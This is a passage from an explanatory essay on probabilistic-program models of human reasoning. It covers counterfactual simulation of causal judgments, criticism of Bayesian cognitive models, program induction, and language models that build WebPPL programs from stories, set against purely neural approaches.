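In a further experiment, 41 people watched 32 videos with two possible causes and rated how responsible each ball was. The "whether" question alone predicted the average ratings with r = 0.61. Adding "how" raised this to 0.82, and adding sufficiency raised it to 0.87. Sufficiency matters when two balls hit E at the same moment and either would have been enough, because people hold both responsible even though neither was necessary.

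Extra questions make it easier to fit any data, especially because Gerstenberg and colleagues used these same ratings to set each question's weight. They therefore also estimated how well each version would predict ratings left out of the fitting, and the full version still did best. It was also the best version for 39 of the 41 participants, although its median correlation with an individual's ratings was only 0.64. Some people cared mainly about "how", and others more about "whether" and sufficiency.

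They also tested a rival model on the same ratings. It used ten visible features, such as a ball's speed and whether it touched E, and reached r = 0.77. Its most useful feature by far was whether force passed from the ball to E, which in these videos is the same as the answer to the "how" question. Someone who rejects counterfactuals could therefore accept that part of the winning model as a fact about force. The case for counterfactuals depends on what the other two questions add, and on the brick and teleport videos.

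The full model is clearly wrong about one video, in which A knocks E through the gate a moment before B would have. Almost everyone gave A nearly full responsibility and B none. The model assigns too little responsibility to A because E would have gone in anyway. Participants agreed unusually closely on this video, so the error is unlikely to be noise in the ratings.

*Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) extends the approach to other cases, including omissions, where something happens because someone or something failed to act. According to Gerstenberg, people making such judgments need a mental model of how situations come about, the ability to change something in it, and the ability to simulate what follows. A Church program can provide all three, but so can other simulators. The 2021 model worked by changing scenes in a physics engine, the kind of software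 that moves objects in video games. The results are therefore better evidence for mental models with explicit steps than for any particular language of thought.

### Do modellers choose what fits?

In 2013 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both at New York University, argued that results like these can mislead because modellers can report the tasks on which people look rational and leave out similar tasks on which they do not. Modellers can also choose a model's assumptions after seeing the data, they argued. In *Supplement to "How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?"*, Marcus and Davis worked through several examples using models with the same structure as the originals.

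Tenenbaum, Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick developed a model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. It assumes that people apply Newtonian physics correctly but see the blocks' positions imprecisely, and it predicted their judgments well. Marcus and Davis applied the model to balance beams, which involve the same physics of weight and leverage. The model implied that people would always answer correctly, but children and many adults make mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot.

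Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to guess the length of a poem from the line number of a friend's favourite line. Their model treated every line as equally likely to be the favourite. But in an online collection of favourite passages, most came from the beginning or end of a poem, and last lines were about twice as common as first lines. Putting these frequencies into the model changes its predictions considerably, so the original fit depended on a false assumption.

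The same problem arises with rules for making decisions. Michael Frank and Goodman modelled how listeners interpret a word when a speaker could call an object either "blue" or "circle". If two of the objects in view are blue and only one is a circle, the speaker in their model chooses "circle" two thirds of the time. Under the standard rule in decision theory, the speaker would always choose "circle" because it is more informative, and the model would make different predictions about listeners.

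Goodman, Frank and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, Griffiths, Battaglia and Hamrick, replied in the same journal with *Relevant and Robust* (2015). Marcus and Davis responded that the reply did nothing to relieve their concerns. Bayesian modellers tend to answer such criticism by saying that a model is a hypothesis about what people assume, and only rarely a claim that people reason optimally. Anyone who doubts an assumption can test it in a new experiment. This answer is reasonable for the poem example, where researchers could ask people which lines they expect to be favourites, but weaker for the balance-beam example, because the same model fails on a closely related task.

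The ping-pong and billiard studies are only partly open to these objections. Gerstenberg and Goodman kept the same definitions when they added the commentator, which left them little room to adjust the model afterwards. But their program adds up the strengths of team members, which suits pulling a rope much better than doubles ping-pong, and they did not test an alternative. In the 82-person billiard experiment, the model took its noise level from one kind of judgment and then predicted another, but the weights in the two-cause experiment had no such independent source.

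Neither study resolves the worry about which tasks researchers choose to report. In their 2024 chapter, Goodman and colleagues write that they already know of questions on which people's answers and the program's predictions start to diverge. They give no examples, though these would help show where the program stops describing people's reasoning well.

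## Obtaining programs from examples and from ordinary language

Researchers wrote the tug-of-war and billiard-ball models by hand, and each covers only its own subject. A spectator who hears that a player has hurt her shoulder takes the injury into account at once, but the tug-of-war program has no variable for injuries until somebody adds one. If people's knowledge takes the form of programs, people need a way to get new ones. Tenenbaum and his colleagues have worked on two ways a learner could do this, by searching for a program that explains some examples or by building one from what she hears and already knows.

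### Searching for a program that fits the examples

In his 1999 doctoral thesis, Tenenbaum studied concept learning with a number game. A player sees a few numbers from 1 to 100 that belong to an unknown concept and judges which other numbers belong to it. One can treat each candidate concept as a short program that picks numbers at random from a set.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. The programs "even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit, but the range contains 50 even numbers and only 7 powers of two. The first program produces these examples with probability (1/50)⁴ and the second with probability (1/7)⁴, which is about 2,600 times as high. A program that lists the four numbers would give them an even higher probability, but it is longer because it must include each number, and the prior favours short programs.

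The hard part is finding good candidate programs among so many possible ones. If a language has 20 building blocks that can follow one another in any order, there are 20¹², or about 4 quadrillion, programs with 12 pieces. Realistic cases have even more possibilities. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) modelled people learning to play simple video games, and a game with just five objects had more than 10²⁰ possible sets of rules.

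DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis, Tenenbaum and others presented in 2021, shortens the search by extending the language as it learns. When the same code appears in several solutions, DreamCoder adds it to a library, and later programs can use it as a single building block. It also trains a neural network to predict which building blocks a new problem needs. Suppose the 12-piece program repeats one 4-piece pattern three times. With that pattern in the library, the program has only 3 pieces, and there are 21³ = 9,261 programs of that length. DreamCoder still has to find the pattern first, among 160,000 candidates, so it depends on encountering easier problems before harder ones.

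Advice can narrow the search too. The model by Colas and colleagues keeps 20 candidate sets of rules and changes one rule at a time. If an earlier player wrote "avoid yellow", a language model estimates, for each set of rules, how likely a player who believed those rules would be to write that. Rules under which yellow objects kill the player then become more probable. Advice helped both the model and the human players learn faster.

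Language models can also propose the programs themselves. Joshua Rule, Tenenbaum and others had tested people on rules for transforming lists of numbers, and their model searched up to 500,000 programs for each new example. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026), which Tenenbaum co-wrote, instead used GPT-4 to propose hypotheses, each made up of an English description and a Python program. Even when limited to 5 proposals, the new model was far better at predicting which of 250 rules people find hard than the older model was with 500,000.

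Their model keeps a small set of hypotheses, revises some of them after each example, and drops those that fit badly. This explains why the order of the examples can lead people to a mistake. People who see the numbers 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39 in that order tend to settle on "numbers around 30". If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of 3 and ignore the exception. Exact conditioning can't explain the difference, because it multiplies the same probabilities in either order and so gives the same posterior. A learner with only a few hypotheses can drop the better one early and fail to recover it. When participants also had to memorise other numbers, they stuck more to their first impression, and the model reproduced this when Piriyakulkij and colleagues cut its hypotheses from 70 to 20.

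This evidence concerns how people reach their conclusions, which the original hypothesis left out. It suggests that people work with a few candidates at a time, but it doesn't show that those candidates are programs.

### Translating sentences into code

People learn much of what they know by being told. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), Wong, Grand and colleagues proposed that understanding a sentence means translating it into a probabilistic program. A language model translates the sentence into a definition, a condition (a piece of evidence) or a query, and probabilistic inference does the reasoning.

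Suppose a commentator says, "Sue wasn't even trying in the first match, and she still beat Bob." With the definitions of the tug-of-war program, this becomes:

```
(condition
  (and (lazy 'sue 'match-1)
       (beats '(sue) '(bob) 'match-1)))
```

"How strong is Sue?" becomes `(query (strength 'sue))`, and "players are lazy in one match out of ten" would become the definition of `lazy`. The language model only has to translate "wasn't even trying" to `lazy`. Inference then estimates Sue's strength at about 12.2, compared with 11.5 after an ordinary win against one opponent. It also raises the probability that Bob was lazy from 10 percent to about 45 percent, although the commentator never mentioned Bob's effort.

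Wong and colleagues gave similar examples involving family relationships, objects on a table and other people's plans, adding tools such as a physics simulator where necessary. The examples illustrated the idea but were not tested against people's judgments. The work was partly motivated by the failures of language models in 2023, which could solve a problem and then fail on a trivially altered version, or state falsehoods as confidently as facts. These observations may not apply to current models.

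### Building a new program for each situation

The 2023 examples mostly relied on someone stating the relevant structure in the program or the text, but everyday descriptions leave most of it out. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) proposed the model synthesis architecture (MSA) to deal with this problem. Tenenbaum is one of the paper's two senior authors.

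Ideally, a reasoner would compute P(A | τ, K), the probability of an answer A given the task τ and everything she knows, K. That is far too much computation. An MSA instead selects the knowledge that seems relevant, builds a small model M from it, and computes P(A | M). In one of the tug-of-war examples, Kay wins the first match but pulls a shoulder muscle, which limits how hard Kay can pull afterwards. The system handles this in five steps:

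1. Parse the observations and questions. The language model turns each one into a line of code. For the injury, it writes a condition using a function called `pulled_muscle_in_shoulder_in_match`, which does not exist yet.
2. Retrieve relevant background. The language model writes down in English that such injuries are rare and that they weaken a player in later matches.
3. Draft a dependency graph. This lists what depends on what. For example, pulling strength depends on intrinsic strength, effort and earlier injuries. The language model produces eight versions of the background and graph, scores them, and keeps the best.
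4. Write a program in WebPPL, including definitions for the missing functions. Here, each player has a 5 percent chance of this injury in a match, and an injured player pulls with 70 percent of their strength. The system keeps the first program that runs.
5. Run inference. The system uses rejection sampling to answer the questions.

The 5 and 70 percent are guesses by the language model. A reader can see them in the program and change them, which is harder to do with an answer that comes straight from a neural network.

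### The Model Olympics experiments

To test the system, Wong and colleagues wrote short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story gives the results of some matches and comes with eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or shooting accuracy in a particular match, and who would win a new match. Participants gave five answers to each question so they could express uncertainty.

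| Experiment | Background in the story | Participants | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full explanation of how each factor affects the result | 78 | 18 |
| 2 | Names of the main factors, with few details | 80 | 18 |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, plus a new detail such as an injury or an energy drink | 20 | 9 |

Another 20 people supplied the new details for experiment 3, which used only tug-of-war and canoe racing. The language model was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024. For comparison, the same model also answered the questions both directly and after writing out its reasoning. The first two experiments included programs the researchers had written by hand.

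The MSA matched people's judgments better overall than the language model did on its own, with or without written reasoning. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) reports an R² of 0.769 between the MSA's average answers and people's across the sports stories, or a correlation of about 0.88. The MSA's answers were generally about as close to people's as one half of the participants' answers were to the other half's. Participants disagreed a good deal, so this standard is less demanding than it sounds.

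The advantage was largest in experiment 3, where nobody could have written the program in advance. In biathlon, the two approaches did about equally well. The language model typically erred by giving too much weight to an upset. In one canoe story, athlete A's teams usually beat athlete C's but lost once. People judged C to be weak, but the language model rated C as particularly strong.

Some choices by the researchers make the results less general. They dropped a fourth sport, synchronised diving, because participants seemed confused and gave widely varying answers. They also selected the nine details in experiment 3 from 81 that participants had written. The MSA could not handle statements about what happened before or after an injury until the researchers gave it functions for the order of events, so it wrote its own programs partly with vocabulary that people had prepared.

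### Do language models need explicit programs?

The baselines in these experiments are now old. Wong and colleagues expected the leading reasoning models to do better on their own and to write better programs inside an MSA. A sceptic can reasonably argue that a strong enough language model forms an adequate internal model of the situation and gains little from a separate program.

The best evidence for this view comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, who had a language model write more than 10,000 stories with a probabilistic program for each, and ran the programs to get posterior distributions. They trained small language models, including Llama-3-8B, to give those distributions as answers. On sports stories, R² with people's judgments rose from 0.509 before training to 0.775 afterwards, about the same as the MSA's 0.769. Because the trained network doesn't write or run a program when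 it answers, a good match with people is weak evidence that people build a program for each new situation. The result still supports probabilistic inference as a description of people's judgments, because the training data came from such inference.

The same study found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, gave answers that were further from the programs' answers than those of untrained Llama-3-8B. The programs contain assumptions that a language model made up, such as how much athletes differ in strength. Someone with other sensible assumptions would also score badly, so the result does not show that Gemini reasons badly.

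A model can match people's judgments without being right. When 31 comes early in the number sequence, people make a mistake that a good model of them must repeat and a good reasoner should avoid. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found a similar conflict in Zendo, a game in which players discover a hidden rule by building structures and learning whether they follow it. Beyond a certain point, giving their model more computation made it less like people. A stronger language model might therefore match human judgments less well because it reasons better.

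*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that, in a problem about doctors and nurses, GPT-4o and Claude both changed their estimates in the direction that Bayes' rule requires. Claude came closer than GPT-4o to the answer that followed from its own starting estimates. But *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that models' answers vary much less than people's, even with settings that increase randomness, though this difference is not necessarily an error.

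Wrong answers may reveal more about how people reason. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied ARC, a set of puzzles in which solvers work out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They gave a language model a correct program for a puzzle and a person's wrong answer, and asked for small edits that would make the program produce that answer. They ran each edited program and kept it only if it reproduced the answer exactly. The edited programs reproduced 49 percent of the wrong answers they analysed, with about three edited lines on average. On some puzzles they also tried every possible one-line change, more than 16 million in all. That search reproduced only 26 percent of the wrong answers to those puzzles, half as many as the language model's edits did.

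The edited programs tended to be simpler than the correct ones, which suggests that people often settle for a rule that is too simple. But the search started from the answer it had to reproduce, so a match does not show that the method could have predicted that answer. Only about 23 percent of the reproduced errors had programs that gave the right result for at least one example the person had seen. People seem unlikely to have adopted the other rules in that form.

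The method also reproduced between 51 and 63 percent of the errors of two neural networks, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. Success with this method therefore can't show that people think in programs unless it also shows that the networks do. Qwen solved 81 percent of the puzzles in this comparison, while people solved an average of 60 percent on a first attempt. LeGris and colleagues note that the most capable models now solve nearly all of the puzzles.

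### World models learned from video

Neural networks can also learn about the world without language. In *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict any small patch of an internet video from any selection of the other patches. They then extracted structure from the network by testing hypothetical changes. To find an object's outline, for instance, they specified that one patch had moved and checked which others the network predicted would move with it. They extracted motion and depth in a similar way, and fed the results back into training so that the network could use them in later predictions.

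The system can condition on partial evidence and work out the effects of a change, two of the main things Tenenbaum and his colleagues use programs for, even though nobody wrote down any objects or laws of physics for it. Its demonstrations mainly concern what scenes look like and how things in them move, which is very different from judging an athlete's effort or a friend's motives. Still, the system makes it harder to argue that a model of the world has to be an explicit program.

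Tenenbaum still defends programs. In the essay *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) describes the investment in large language models as a bet that superhuman AI could emerge simply from learning patterns in language at sufficient scale. He thinks intelligence involves far more than language, as young children show. He adds in the rest of the title that language, probabilistic programs and Bayesian models together "Will Get You Pretty Far".

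The point about children is a good reason to doubt that language alone explains human thought, but it does not favour programs over a network that learns from video. Language models have also changed. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train these models to reason. So far this training has focused on solving problems rather than on probabilistic inference, and the researchers leave open whether future models could learn sound inference by themselves.

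### Which language should the programs use?

The MSA writes every model in one general-purpose language. Chandra and colleagues propose a specialised language for thinking about other minds, which raises a problem that is easy to miss in a general-purpose language. A program about someone walking through a maze needs to include the fact that walls are solid, but that fact is not part of anyone's understanding of minds. They would build only the general principles about beliefs and desires into the language and let each program draw on outside knowledge for the rest.

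Such languages could help a system that builds models on demand. The system would not have to work out what wanting something means each time, and a smaller language would leave it fewer programs to search. But it would also have to decide which language to use for each situation, and many situations involve both physics and other minds.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues instead loosen the language, writing hypotheses in a mix of English and Python because English is better for vague ideas and code for precise ones. In one application, a shopping assistant asks questions to find out which product a customer wants. Python can't easily express whether a particular shampoo fits a customer's answer, so a language model makes that judgment rather than code. The assistant still chooses its questions by a probabilistic calculation. But if a language of thought can include English sentences that only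 a neural network can interpret, the theory becomes much harder to distinguish from the view that neural networks can do the reasoning themselves.
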